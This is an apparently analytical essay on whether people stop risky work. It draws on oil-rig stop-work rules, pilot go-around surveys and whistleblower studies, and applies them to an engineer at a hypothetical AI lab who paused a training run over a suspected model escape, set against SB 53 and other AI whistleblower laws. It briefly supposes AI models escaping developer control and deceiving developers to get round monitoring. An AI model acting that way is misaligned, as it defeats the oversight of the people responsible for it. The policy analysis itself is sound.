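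The same subsidy would make Carrow careless about preventing false alarms. It would lose only $2 million from each false alarm, so it would not spend $3 million on better records to prevent a loss of $20 million. *Acting with AI* (2026) raises this problem, known as moral hazard, as an objection to relying on insurance alone. If the public paid the full cost, Carrow would lose nothing by pausing at the faintest suspicion, and it might be tempted to claim compensation for a halt it had wanted for another reason.

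Public payment makes more sense when a government orders the pause. Officials then decide whether to stop, how much and for how long, and a bill for the damage would give them a reason to check the evidence first. In June 2026 the US government made those decisions about Anthropic's models, and other people bore most of the losses. Still, billing the Treasury is a weaker incentive than billing a company, because the officials who sign the order don't pay the bill.

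## Does fear of blame keep people from stopping work?

On American offshore oil rigs, every worker has the authority to stop dangerous work, and the law protects them from punishment for using it. Few airlines reprimand a pilot for abandoning a landing, yet pilots mostly don't abandon landings readily, which suggests that fear of official punishment isn't the main thing holding them back. There is little evidence on whether rig workers stop work readily.

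### The right to stop on an offshore rig

The US offshore safety regulator, BSEE, introduced stop-work authority in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), three years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. According to FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, companies must give all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work or refuse a task when the danger is imminent, meaning that someone could reasonably expect it to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives a stop-work order must obey at once. Work resumes when the person with ultimate authority on the facility determines that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists", and that decision must be recorded in writing.

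The rule protects people who stop work in good faith, because the test is what someone could reasonably expect, so it should cover false alarms. It does not deal with the cost of the idle rig. It also leaves the restart to someone on the facility, whereas off Newfoundland an unresolved dispute goes to an official. According to C-NLOER's *Work Refusals*, a worker there can keep refusing a task until satisfied with the employer's remedy or until a safety officer has investigated.

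Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) point out in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* that stop-work policies often make workers responsible for stopping, which gives a company grounds to blame those who carried on before an accident.

Workers on some rigs did fear reprisals before the rule. About a month before the blowout, the safety consultants Lloyd's Register examined four rigs run by Transocean, including the Deepwater Horizon. Energy Voice reports that 43% of workers on the four rigs, and about 54% on the Deepwater Horizon, feared reprisals for reporting problems. Nearly 40% said the company typically investigated past problems only to assign blame. Workers also said they "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*. British inspectors who had visited four of Transocean's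 North Sea rigs the year before described a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. They also praised the company's training.

The Lloyd's Register survey covered one company and asked about reporting problems, which is a milder step than stopping work. Good figures on how often offshore workers have used their authority to stop work since 2013 are hard to find. The National Academies' *Important Messages and Potential Next Steps* (2018) records contrasting impressions from speakers at a 2018 workshop. One welcomed the expanded use of this authority and said it works well as long as people are able to use it. Another complained that workers lacked confidence, so they tended to stop and call the office when they saw a problem.

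### Why pilots land anyway

Aviation has much better numbers. In a go-around, the crew abandons a landing and climbs away to try again. Airlines generally require one if the approach is still unstable below a set height, for example because the aircraft is coming in too fast or too steeply. According to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon only about 3% of those. In 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable and crews abandon about 12 of them.

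The report draws on a survey of 2,340 pilots. Each described either their last go-around or their last landing from an unstable approach. If a pilot had done both, the researchers chose at random which one to ask about, so the comparison would depend less on the pilot's temperament.

Official punishment explains very little of the pilots' behaviour. Depending on the group, 3% to 7% said their company reprimands pilots for going around, while 43% to 50% said it reprimands them for landing from an unstable approach. Pilots who had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach rated what influenced their decision from 1 to 4, with 4 being a strong influence.

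| Influence on the decision | Went around | Landed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Instability of the aircraft** | 2.98 | 1.57 |
| **Own experience** | 2.61 | 2.68 |
| **Peer or professional pressure to land** | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| **Reluctance to handle the demands of a go-around** | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| **Commercial pressure, such as passengers' connections** | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| **Company pressure to land** | 1.27 | 1.25 |

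Pilots who landed felt more pressure from their peers than from their company, but gave neither much weight. They mostly thought they could manage. They rated the risk of the instability at 2.36 on average on a six-point scale, compared with 4.20 for those who went around. Many also considered their company's criteria unrealistic.

These accounts rely on memory, and a pilot who landed safely may remember less danger than there was. Blajev and Curtis suspect that the complaint about the criteria is partly rationalization. The pilots who landed were also much more likely to say afterwards that they should have decided differently.

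Colleagues can influence the decision either way. Among pilots who went around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. Pilots who landed were more likely to feel uncomfortable about challenging others or being challenged.

Wanting to arrive puts pressure on pilots even when nobody threatens them. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking*, which covers helicopters and small aeroplanes, describes "plan continuation bias", in which pilots keep to their plan despite signs that another course would be safer.

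### What no-blame policies changed

Blajev and Curtis recommend "no fault" go-around policies, but most operators had already adopted favourable go-around policies over the previous two decades, according to *No Harm, No Foul, Just Go-around* (2018), an AIN column by the pilot and safety consultant Stuart Lau. Approaches became more stable over that time, at least at the airlines that share data, but crews still landed from 97% of the unstable ones.

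There are no earlier figures to show how much the policies helped, but they clearly weren't enough. A few airlines do far better, and a couple told the project off the record that their crews comply almost 100% of the time. The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) also found large differences in compliance between airlines and called for more research into whether training, culture or something else explains them.

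One likely reason for the low rate is that landing from an unstable approach usually has no consequences either. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Curtis told a 2014 conference that pilots who ignore the policy get "no feedback one way or the other". If only other people's reactions mattered, and going around caused a pilot 1 unit of embarrassment (f) while landing caused 0.1 (m), the formula f/(f + m) would give a stopping threshold of 91%. A no-blame policy lowers f, but the threshold stays high if m is even lower.

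Airlines also demand go-arounds that pilots consider pointless. Most unstable landings end safely, and go-arounds can be dangerous too. One in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The project therefore recommends not requiring go-arounds on very low-risk approaches, adding automatic alerts, and following up every unstable landing without punishing the pilot. The follow-up would raise m a little because pilots would have to explain their decision.

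### Crews that stop every week

Havinga and colleagues found that stopping work was common at a water utility. Over three months, the lead researcher rode along with six pipe repair crews. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. Two-person crews stopped a job more than once a week on average.

A crew might stop because it lacked the right tools, needed more people or expected the job to outlast the shift. It then returned the job to the dispatchers and told them what the next crew would need. The crews did not have to justify these decisions. They knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not been punished for it.

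Safety checklists had much less effect. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when an operator realised that his job was inside a rail corridor and needed a rail observer. Crews thought some other checklist items were impossible for anyone to follow, so handing the job to another crew would have achieved nothing.

Concern for other people could keep a crew working. Operators were less willing to stop if a household had no water, if stopping would leave an open hole in the street, or if no other crew was free. Crews at the most remote depot talked most about the burden on colleagues, probably because they were more likely to hear what happened to the jobs they gave up.

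The study covers only ten operators, and many of the handovers had more to do with efficiency than danger. Even so, it suggests that people stop more easily when they can pass the work on without accusing anyone of being unsafe.

### Formal and informal penalties

Formal penalties are those an employer imposes openly, such as a reprimand, a lost bonus or dismissal. Informal penalties include extra work after a stop, colleagues' irritation and a missed promotion.

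Few airline pilots expect a reprimand for going around, so informal penalties seem to matter more to them. Formal and informal penalties are harder to separate in the offshore evidence, because a worker who fears "reprisals" may be thinking of dismissal or of an unpleasant month on the rig. E&P, an oil industry magazine, reports that people hesitate to intervene because they fear the response of colleagues and subordinates as well as seniors. Clients can add to the pressure. IMCA's *Stop work authority enforced* (2021) describes a ship's master who refused to pick up a fuel tank without suitable lifting gear, and notes that masters often have to manage clients' expectations.

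Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) found in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* that stopping depends on circumstances as well as individual willingness. Their focus group participants mentioned job security and fear of how others would respond. A manager can damage someone's career by passing them over for promotion without mentioning the stop, so a ban on reprisals is difficult to enforce. Participants did find formal policies useful in one respect, because a worker could cite the policy as the reason for stopping.

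Formal penalties probably matter most where a company is known for punishing people, as Transocean seems to have been. Removing them still leaves informal penalties and the belief that the danger is manageable. In the pilots' survey, that belief was more strongly associated with landing than any kind of pressure was.

### Toyota's cord

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which turns on a light and a sound to call the team leader. The line keeps moving at first. If the worker and leader fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the worker's station, the leader cancels the alarm. Otherwise, the line stops.

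Suppose it costs $5 of the leader's time to answer a pull of the cord and $10,000 to stop the line. If one pull in 50 leads to a stop, the average pull costs $205. If every pull stopped the line immediately, each would cost $10,005, about 49 times as much. The worker also risks less blame, because pulling the cord is a request for help and the leader shares the decision to stop.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alerts follows much the same order, with investigation first. That is sensible for a loose bolt, which will still be there when the team leader arrives, but a model may escape during the investigation. A lab could instead let any engineer pause a run for half an hour, after which a senior colleague would have to decide whether to extend the pause.

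### How far an AI lab resembles a cockpit

A go-around usually burns some fuel and delays the flight by a few minutes. The alarm at Carrow was far more expensive, so the informal penalties in a lab are probably heavier. Pilots continue most unstable approaches even though they are on board. An engineer who lets a risky release go ahead is rarely in such direct danger, although she may be less sure of her judgement than a captain with thousands of hours of experience.

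A flight crew knows within minutes whether a landing went well. Most landings do, so crews can come to believe that the limits are too strict. A lab may wait much longer to learn whether releasing a model was safe, since misuse could stay hidden for months. Someone who blocks a release may never learn whether she was right, while her opponents can point to every earlier release that did no visible harm.

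A lab has more time to decide on a release than a pilot has to decide on a landing, so staff can get a second opinion. But colleagues also have weeks to make plans around the launch date, which could make the release harder to stop.

The water crews may be a better model for training runs. If a lab could move a suspicious task to a more tightly sealed environment, an engineer could hand the task over without ending it.

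No comparable survey of AI lab staff seems to exist, but a lab could measure its own compliance. OpenAI, for example, could count the critical alerts that nobody cleared within 30 minutes and check how many led to a pause. Managers should check this figure before they assume the rule works. The 34 airline managers who estimated their industry's compliance with go-around policies put it at 20% on average, more than six times the true rate.

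## Do whistleblower protections and rewards bring false reports?

Employees who expose corporate fraud often suffer for it, even when they are right. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors, journalists or the securities regulator did. Of the 27 employee whistleblowers, 37% hid their identity, and 82% of the rest lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or saw their duties change significantly.

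Very few of these employees can have raised a false alarm, because the researchers left out lawsuits that a court had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. If a lab punished 82% of correct alarms, even an engineer who faced the same penalty for a false alarm as for a missed one would speak up only if she thought the danger at least 85% likely.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that the 82% figure describes just 17 people. Their own study covers 5,138 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered. In the court documents they obtained, more than a third of employee whistleblowers said the company had fired them. Others described harassment (16%), threats (10%) or demotion (6%),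 and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and people who have just lost a job are probably more willing to sue.

The lasting damage to whistleblowers' careers looks smaller. Dey and colleagues found career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, who on average had a new job within about a year. For 52%, the new job was at least as good as the old one. The researchers also used whistleblowers' neighbourhoods to estimate their incomes, and put the loss at $5,500 to $6,500 a year compared with similar colleagues, even ten years later.

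### Protection in a laboratory

Outside a laboratory, researchers seldom know which reports were false or how much wrongdoing went unreported. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider avoided this problem in *Whistleblower Protection* (2018; final version published 2020) by running an experiment with 600 students in Hamburg.

The students played in groups of four. An employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, which harmed a bystander. An employee decided whether to report the employer if the rule was broken, and whether to do so if it wasn't. A prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and had to pay to investigate. At the end of the round the employer could fire the employee, unless a protection rule prevented it. About half the employees had a good reason to lie, because their productivity was low and the employer would profit from replacing them whatever they did.

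The first figure in each pair below is for these low-productivity employees, and the second is for the productive ones.

| Who gets protection | Reported real misconduct | Reported an innocent employer | Reports that prosecutors investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 93% |
| **Anyone who reports** | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 65% |
| **Anyone whose report leads to an investigation** | 90% / 81% | 72% / 27% | 79% |
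| **Only those whom an investigation proves right** | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 79% |
| **The same, but investigators miss 30% of real misconduct** | 86% / 76% | 22% / 17% | 73% |

Protecting everyone who reported raised true reports by 21 to 25 percentage points. It raised false reports by 24 points among productive employees and by 58 points among the others. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%, and prosecutors became less willing to act on reports. Despite the extra true reports, employers broke the rule at least as often as they had without any protection.

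Of the 44 students who played a productive employee with an innocent employer under this rule, 16 never filed a false report and 10 always did. Those 10 were more risk-averse on average. They may have lied to protect themselves from dismissal, although employers almost never fired a productive employee who had not filed a report. In another version of the game, the employer lost 10 points for every investigation, but employees lied about as often.

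When protection depended on proof, false reports nearly disappeared among productive employees in the experiment, and true reports stayed common. But the employees always knew whether the employer had broken the rule, so every false report was a lie. This weakens the case for protecting only people who turn out to be right, because the engineer at Carrow did not know whether the model was escaping, and no rule could have made her certain that night.

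The experiment probably exaggerates how often people would lie at work. False reports never looked implausible to the prosecutor, and they carried no penalty. Protection also barred the employer from firing the employee for any reason. If a lab promised only not to punish people for reporting, and could still dismiss them for poor work, a weak employee would gain much less from inventing a danger.

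### Do rewards attract liars?

A reward might tempt people who have nothing to report and no job to protect. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested how money affects reporting with 471 participants at a Californian university. Participants formed small firms in which a manager could break the law to increase the firm's earnings, which took 2 points from each of six members of the public. Employees said in advance whether they would report this. They lost 5 points if they reported, and in some sessions they also gained 10 as a reward.

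In one experiment, a reward raised the share of participants willing to report by about 36 percentage points when the public did not know it was losing money, and by about 21 points when the public knew. Participants could not report an innocent manager, so the experiment did not test whether rewards lead to false reports.

In some sessions of the experiment, members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. When the public did not know about the harm, the prospect of these messages lowered willingness to report by about 16 points. When the public knew, the prospect raised it by about as much, though mainly when there was also a reward. An engineer who stops a model before it does any damage is closer to the first case, because nobody outside can see the danger.

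Offering people money to report can also discourage them. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, a field experiment at the Afghan education ministry, Fiorin asked employees to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance and offered some of them payment. The payment could backfire because people disliked being paid to harm others. Staff at a lab that offered a bounty for every halted run might react the same way, especially if the halt cost a colleague a bonus.

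Another option is to punish insiders who fail to report. In a laboratory experiment by Schmolke and Utikal (2016), fines for not reporting, rewards and even simple commands all increased reporting, and fines worked best. That fits the earlier formula for the stopping threshold, but banks' duty to report suspicious payments shows that fear of fines can also produce many weak reports.

### What happened when rewards grew

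The False Claims Act gives a successful whistleblower 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues compared health care, where these rewards are available because the government pays many of the bills, with industries where they rarely are. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. Frivolous lawsuits made up a smaller share of cases in health care, which suggests that the rewards did not attract false reports. But the researchers counted shareholders' lawsuits that failed or settled for small sums, which is at best an indirect measure of false reports by employees.

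Dey and colleagues had a better test, because three appeals-court rulings had made whistleblowing more lucrative in some parts of the United States but not in others. Courts in the affected areas then received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, the share of cases it joined rose by about 3%, and so did the share that settled. If most of the extra lawsuits had been baseless, officials would presumably have dismissed them quickly and these shares would have fallen.

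If 28 out of 100 lawsuits settled before the rulings, and the 3% means percentage points, there would be about 107 lawsuits after the rulings, of which 33 would settle and 74 would not. That is five more successes and two more failures. On this rough calculation, the larger rewards brought in some weak cases but more good ones.

Settlements are an imperfect sign of merit, though. One of the three rulings let whistleblowers and companies settle without the government's consent if the government had not joined the case. This may have led to settlements that had little to do with stronger evidence, and given the Justice Department a reason to join more cases to police them. Overall, fewer than 30% of the lawsuits settled. Dey and colleagues take this to mean that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. But a case can have merit without enough evidence, and many honest people presumably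 sued over something they could not prove.

The researchers put the expected reward at about $140,000, which would make up for more than 20 years of the average income loss. But most lawsuits end without a settlement, so a typical whistleblower may get nothing and still earn less for years.

FREE Policy Briefs, which publishes research summaries by economists, cites only a few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reporting under the American schemes. VoxEU likewise says false reports have not been a major problem in the US. However, part of the evidence comes from agencies that run the schemes and have an interest in calling them a success. The known cases also exclude any false reports that went undetected.

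### Reports inside the company

An alarm about a training run normally goes to a colleague or a manager, as the engineer's did. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is the largest study of internal reports, covering nearly two million of them from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, the main result is that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller.

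A lab with many internal alarms is not necessarily badly run. Stubben and Welch (2018) argue in a summary of their research, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, that a high number of reports is a sign of managers trying to deal with problems early. But good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, in which case the reports themselves may achieve less than they appear to.

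NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems, supplied the data. *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting*, an article on NAVEX's website by one of the researchers, adds that second-hand reports proved more credible than people had assumed. A lab that accepted alarms only from people who saw the problem directly might therefore lose useful warnings.

### How far does protection raise each kind of report?

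The experiments leave little doubt that people report more real misconduct when they are better protected or better rewarded. The size of protection's effect in real workplaces is much less certain. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, affected how often employees exposed fraud. The protections may have been too weak, or employees may not have trusted them. It may also have been too early to tell, because the sample ends in 2004, only two years after the law passed.

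In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg and colleagues saw lies more than triple among employees who were about to lose their jobs, but the American reward schemes seem to have attracted few proven liars. The most likely explanation is that lying had no downside in the experiment but is risky in court. A False Claims Act whistleblower has to file a lawsuit, hand over the evidence and wait, often for years. The law also bars claims that copy an earlier lawsuit or repeat public information.

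An internal alarm at a lab is closer to the experiment in one way, because raising it takes only a phone call. But colleagues can check it within hours, and an engineer who invents a danger has to keep working with the people she deceived. I expect protection there to bring many more honest alarms, a good share of them mistaken, and few lies. No field study has measured this, and field evidence from 2025 and 2026, which might do so, seems to be missing.

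### Large rewards need accurate courts

In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (2017, final version 2021), Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo work out when a reward scheme attracts honest reports and deters dishonest ones. In their model, a court first judges the company. If the whistleblower loses that case, a court may then judge whether they knowingly reported something false.

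In a hypothetical example, a successful report earns $2 million, retaliation costs everyone who reports $100,000, and the court accepts 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones. On average, an honest employee gains $1.5 million by reporting, and a liar gains $100,000. If there is also a $500,000 penalty for fabrication, and prosecutors impose it on half of the liars whose reports the court rejects, a liar loses $125,000 on average, so only honest reports are worth making.

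The scheme no longer deters false reports if the court is less accurate. If the court accepts 60% of true reports and 40% of false ones, a liar gains $550,000 on average despite the penalty. The penalty would have to exceed about $2.3 million to make lying unprofitable. Few employees could pay that, and a court this unreliable would probably impose it on some honest people too.

If the court's standard of proof is too high, employees never report and the company has nothing to fear from breaking the law. If the standard is too low, employees accuse guilty and innocent companies alike, so the company gains nothing by obeying the law and breaks it. Greater accuracy is the only change in the model that helps in every respect.

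Retaliation makes it harder to balance rewards against penalties for false reports. If the company can punish a whistleblower in ways that a court cannot see, nobody will report unless the reward reaches a certain minimum, whatever the penalty for lying. Larger rewards then require tougher penalties. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that reward schemes are unworkable where courts are imprecise or penalties for false reports are mild.

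An AI lab that paid for correct alarms would have to decide for itself which ones were correct, and few labs could claim to judge with 80% accuracy whether a model would have caused harm. The payments would also have to be large. In the earlier example, a false alarm cost the engineer five months' pay and a missed one cost her a month's. The lab would have to pay her more than 19 months' salary for each correct alarm to make her speak up at a one in five chance of danger. Cutting her penalty for a false alarm to about a week's pay would have the same effect, without requiring a ruling on who was right or giving anyone a reason to invent a danger.

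The model also implies that people should not be required to report internally first, because guilty managers could buy the employee's silence. This objection is sound when managers are hiding a crime, but it is less relevant when an AI model might be escaping, since the people who can halt the run are inside the lab.

### A mistake is not a lie

The engineer at Carrow raised a false alarm, but she had seen real requests to a real address. Someone who forged those requests in the logs to spite a rival team would also have raised a false alarm. A rule based only on whether the danger existed would treat both people the same way.

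| Rule | Honest but mistaken | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect anyone who reports** | Protected | Protected |
| **Protect reasonable belief** | Protected if the evidence looked good at the time | Protected only if the lie is convincing |
| **Protect only reports that prove true** | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| **Punish knowing falsehood** | Safe, unless the court errs | Punished if someone can prove the lie |

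Only the rules about belief and about knowing falsehood can separate a mistake from a lie. They work best together, because the first protects an engineer who is honestly mistaken and the second deters a forger. Applying either rule means establishing what the person knew, which can be difficult. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that whistleblowers' claims often involve complicated inside information, so a judge may find a baseless claim reasonable.

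The US Labor Department's workplace safety agency decided 27,921 whistleblower cases between 2006 and 2016 and dismissed 56% of them. A dismissal does not show that the employee lied, or even that they were wrong.

A whistleblower's motive is also a poor guide to whether a report is true. Dyck and colleagues found that 29% of the whistleblowers they could identify were also involved in lawsuits over wrongful dismissal. The researchers could not tell whether the company had fired these people for speaking up or whether they had spoken up in revenge. Either way, the evidence of fraud had passed the researchers' checks.

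### Belief or proof?

*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier version of the Hamburg study, calls the two main approaches "belief-based" and "fact-based" protection. American and British law generally use belief-based protection, the good-faith protection that a lab would need if it had to bear the cost of its false alarms. *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023) finds considerable differences between American and European rules on both protection and rewards. The statutes that cover AI staff also vary.

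Fact-based protection would do almost nothing for the engineer at Carrow, because she would still be penalized for a false alarm. Her stopping threshold would stay at 83%, which was calculated on the assumption that nobody would punish her for a correct alarm. Belief-based protection would remove the official part of the penalty for a false alarm. She would still have to put up with irritated colleagues, but she would no longer risk her bonus.

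Proof can also come too late to save a whistleblower's job. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention a German nurse in a home for the elderly who lost her job after correctly reporting her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights took her side.

Protection based on what a person believed will also cover some liars, and a lab might reasonably worry about people who raise an alarm just before a bad performance review. The lab could address most of this problem by recording reviews before it learns of any alarm, and by promising protection only from punishment for the alarm, not from every other decision. It makes more sense to base rewards on whether the danger was real. If a lab pays only when an investigation confirms the danger, a lie will usually earn nothing, and engineers still won't be penalized for honest mistakes.

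Someone still has to be able to confirm the danger. Fraud leaves behind invoices, emails and bank transfers. Under the False Claims Act, officials typically investigate for about two years without telling the company, which keeps operating in the meantime. A pause costs money from the first hour, so a lab has far less time to find out whether the person who called for the pause was right.

Some AI alarms leave good records too. Carrow's investigators could trace the address because the network had logged every request. But an engineer may warn that the next model will help somebody build a weapon. If the lab holds the model back, nobody can test that forecast, and fact-based protection might never cover her. She can still write down what she saw, how likely she thought the danger was and what she had no time to check. A reviewer could use that note to judge whether her belief was reasonable,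 even if the danger remains unproven.

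## What protects an AI lab employee whose alarm proves wrong?

Good-faith protection should cover the engineer at Carrow, who had real evidence and misread it. Whether she has it depends on where she works, what her job is and which danger she reported. Suppose Carrow is in California and takes in more than $500 million a year. It dismisses her a month after the false alarm, and her manager brings up the nine lost days.

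### What California requires of her

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Her protection depends first on her job, because only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law. According to FindLaw, that means someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring. An engineer who watches training runs for escapes should qualify, but it is hard to tell which other staff would. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the definition could cover anyone with some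 responsibility for information security, or only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. If the colleague who mislabelled the server had raised the alarm instead, they might have had no protection.

The employee can be wrong and still be protected if she had "reasonable cause to believe" that her information revealed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, according to the law's text on FindLaw. Another engineer would take requests to an unknown outside address seriously as evidence. The employee put the chance of an escape at only one in five, but that is arguably enough to make the danger substantial. No court appears to have ruled on how likely the harm has to be.

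The size of the danger could be a bigger problem for her, because this part of the law covers only catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. An escape that cost $2 billion would qualify if more than $1 billion of the loss was property damage, but one that cost $200 million would not, although Carrow should still have paused for it at any probability above 9%. So an engineer could have no protection under this part of the law for raising an alarm that her employer should want.

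She would also have to make that estimate in the middle of the night. The Institute for Law & AI worries that the difficulty will keep people quiet. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes a campaigner who says a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". The article's comparison table lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs, which is too harsh. The law covers warnings of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, as the article acknowledges elsewhere.

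Staff also have a route that avoids the threshold. Any employee, whatever their job, is protected when reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May partly to meet this law. If Carrow's framework promised to halt any run within an hour of a suspected escape, and the run was still going after two hours, someone in the billing department would be protected for reporting it. The more specific a lab's published promises are, the more of its employees' alarms the law covers, which unfortunately also gives the lab a reason to keep its promises vague.

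### The anonymous channel

Developers above the $500 million threshold must let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The employee gets a monthly update on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter.

To use this channel, an employee only has to believe in the danger "in good faith", which is easier than showing reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI points out that she can use it properly and still be unprotected. Suppose an engineer honestly panics over a log entry that any of her colleagues would have recognised as routine. If she reports it and Carrow identifies and punishes her, she has no claim under this part of the law. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company to look for the person behind a report, and on a small safety team that person would be easy to find.

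Anonymity would not have helped the engineer at Carrow, who had to phone somebody because she thought the model might escape that night. The anonymous channel suits slower dangers, such as a flawed test that the lab plans to rely on in three months.

### What she could win

If she sues, she first has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. Carrow must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Her manager's remark about the nine days would make that difficult. A judge can intervene before the trial, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to do so. If she wins, the judge can also make Carrow pay her legal costs.

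The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. A lab therefore risks losing much more in the employee's lawsuit than in penalties to the state for retaliation.

When a false alarm cost her five months' pay and a missed alarm cost her one month's, she needed to be at least 83% sure of a real problem before speaking up. If the law made good her loss from a false alarm half the time, her expected loss would fall to two and a half months' pay, and her threshold to 71%. For her to speak up at a one in five chance, the law would have to make good her loss 95% of the time. Few legal remedies are that reliable, so a lab that relies on the statute alone will probably miss a lot of alarms.

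### The same engineer in Dublin or New York

If Carrow employed her in Dublin, she could use the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2, 2026. She would be protected even if she turned out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true when she reported it. Her motives would be irrelevant. EU countries must also penalise people who knowingly report something false, which would include an engineer who forged the logs.

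It covers contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. But it protects her less well because it covers breaches of the law rather than dangers in general. The AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a careless lab may well be in breach. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Carrow could argue that an alarm about an unfinished model fell outside the Act.

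New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also regulates the developers of the largest models. According to San Francisco Public Press, the state will rely on its existing whistleblower law, which already applies, to protect AI staff. That law covers anyone, including contractors, who reasonably believes that something poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute for Law & AI notes that a significant harm to a single person can be enough. The engineer would probably be better off under this general law than under the one California wrote for AI.

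### The bill in Congress

At private companies, federal law mostly protects reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen July's attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. They consider it unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

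Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still showed it in committee in early June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Two House members had also circulated a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, with its own whistleblower rules. Neither proposal was law in August, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to improve the details.

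The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe that they are reporting an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". The bill defines a violation as a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, which is slightly narrower than its supporters' description of it as protecting reports of such a danger. When the engineer rang the head of research, nobody had failed to respond to anything, and the run stopped soon afterwards, so her report may not qualify. The other category may suit her better, since it includes any lapse in security that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology, and a gap that lets a model escape might also let someone steal it. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

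An employee who won would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. If she had an even chance of winning, double back pay would on average restore the wages she had lost. She would have to complain first to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court only if the department had not decided within 180 days.

### Who falls through the gaps

| | California's SB 53 | EU Directive and AI Act | New York labour law | Senate bill |
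|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contractors** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Staff outside safety roles** | Only for violations of the law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Dangers that break no law** | Only catastrophic ones | Generally no | Yes, if substantial and specific | Yes, if the response was inadequate |
| **Going to the press** | No explicit protection | In an emergency, or after official channels fail | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |
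| **Unvested shares** | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

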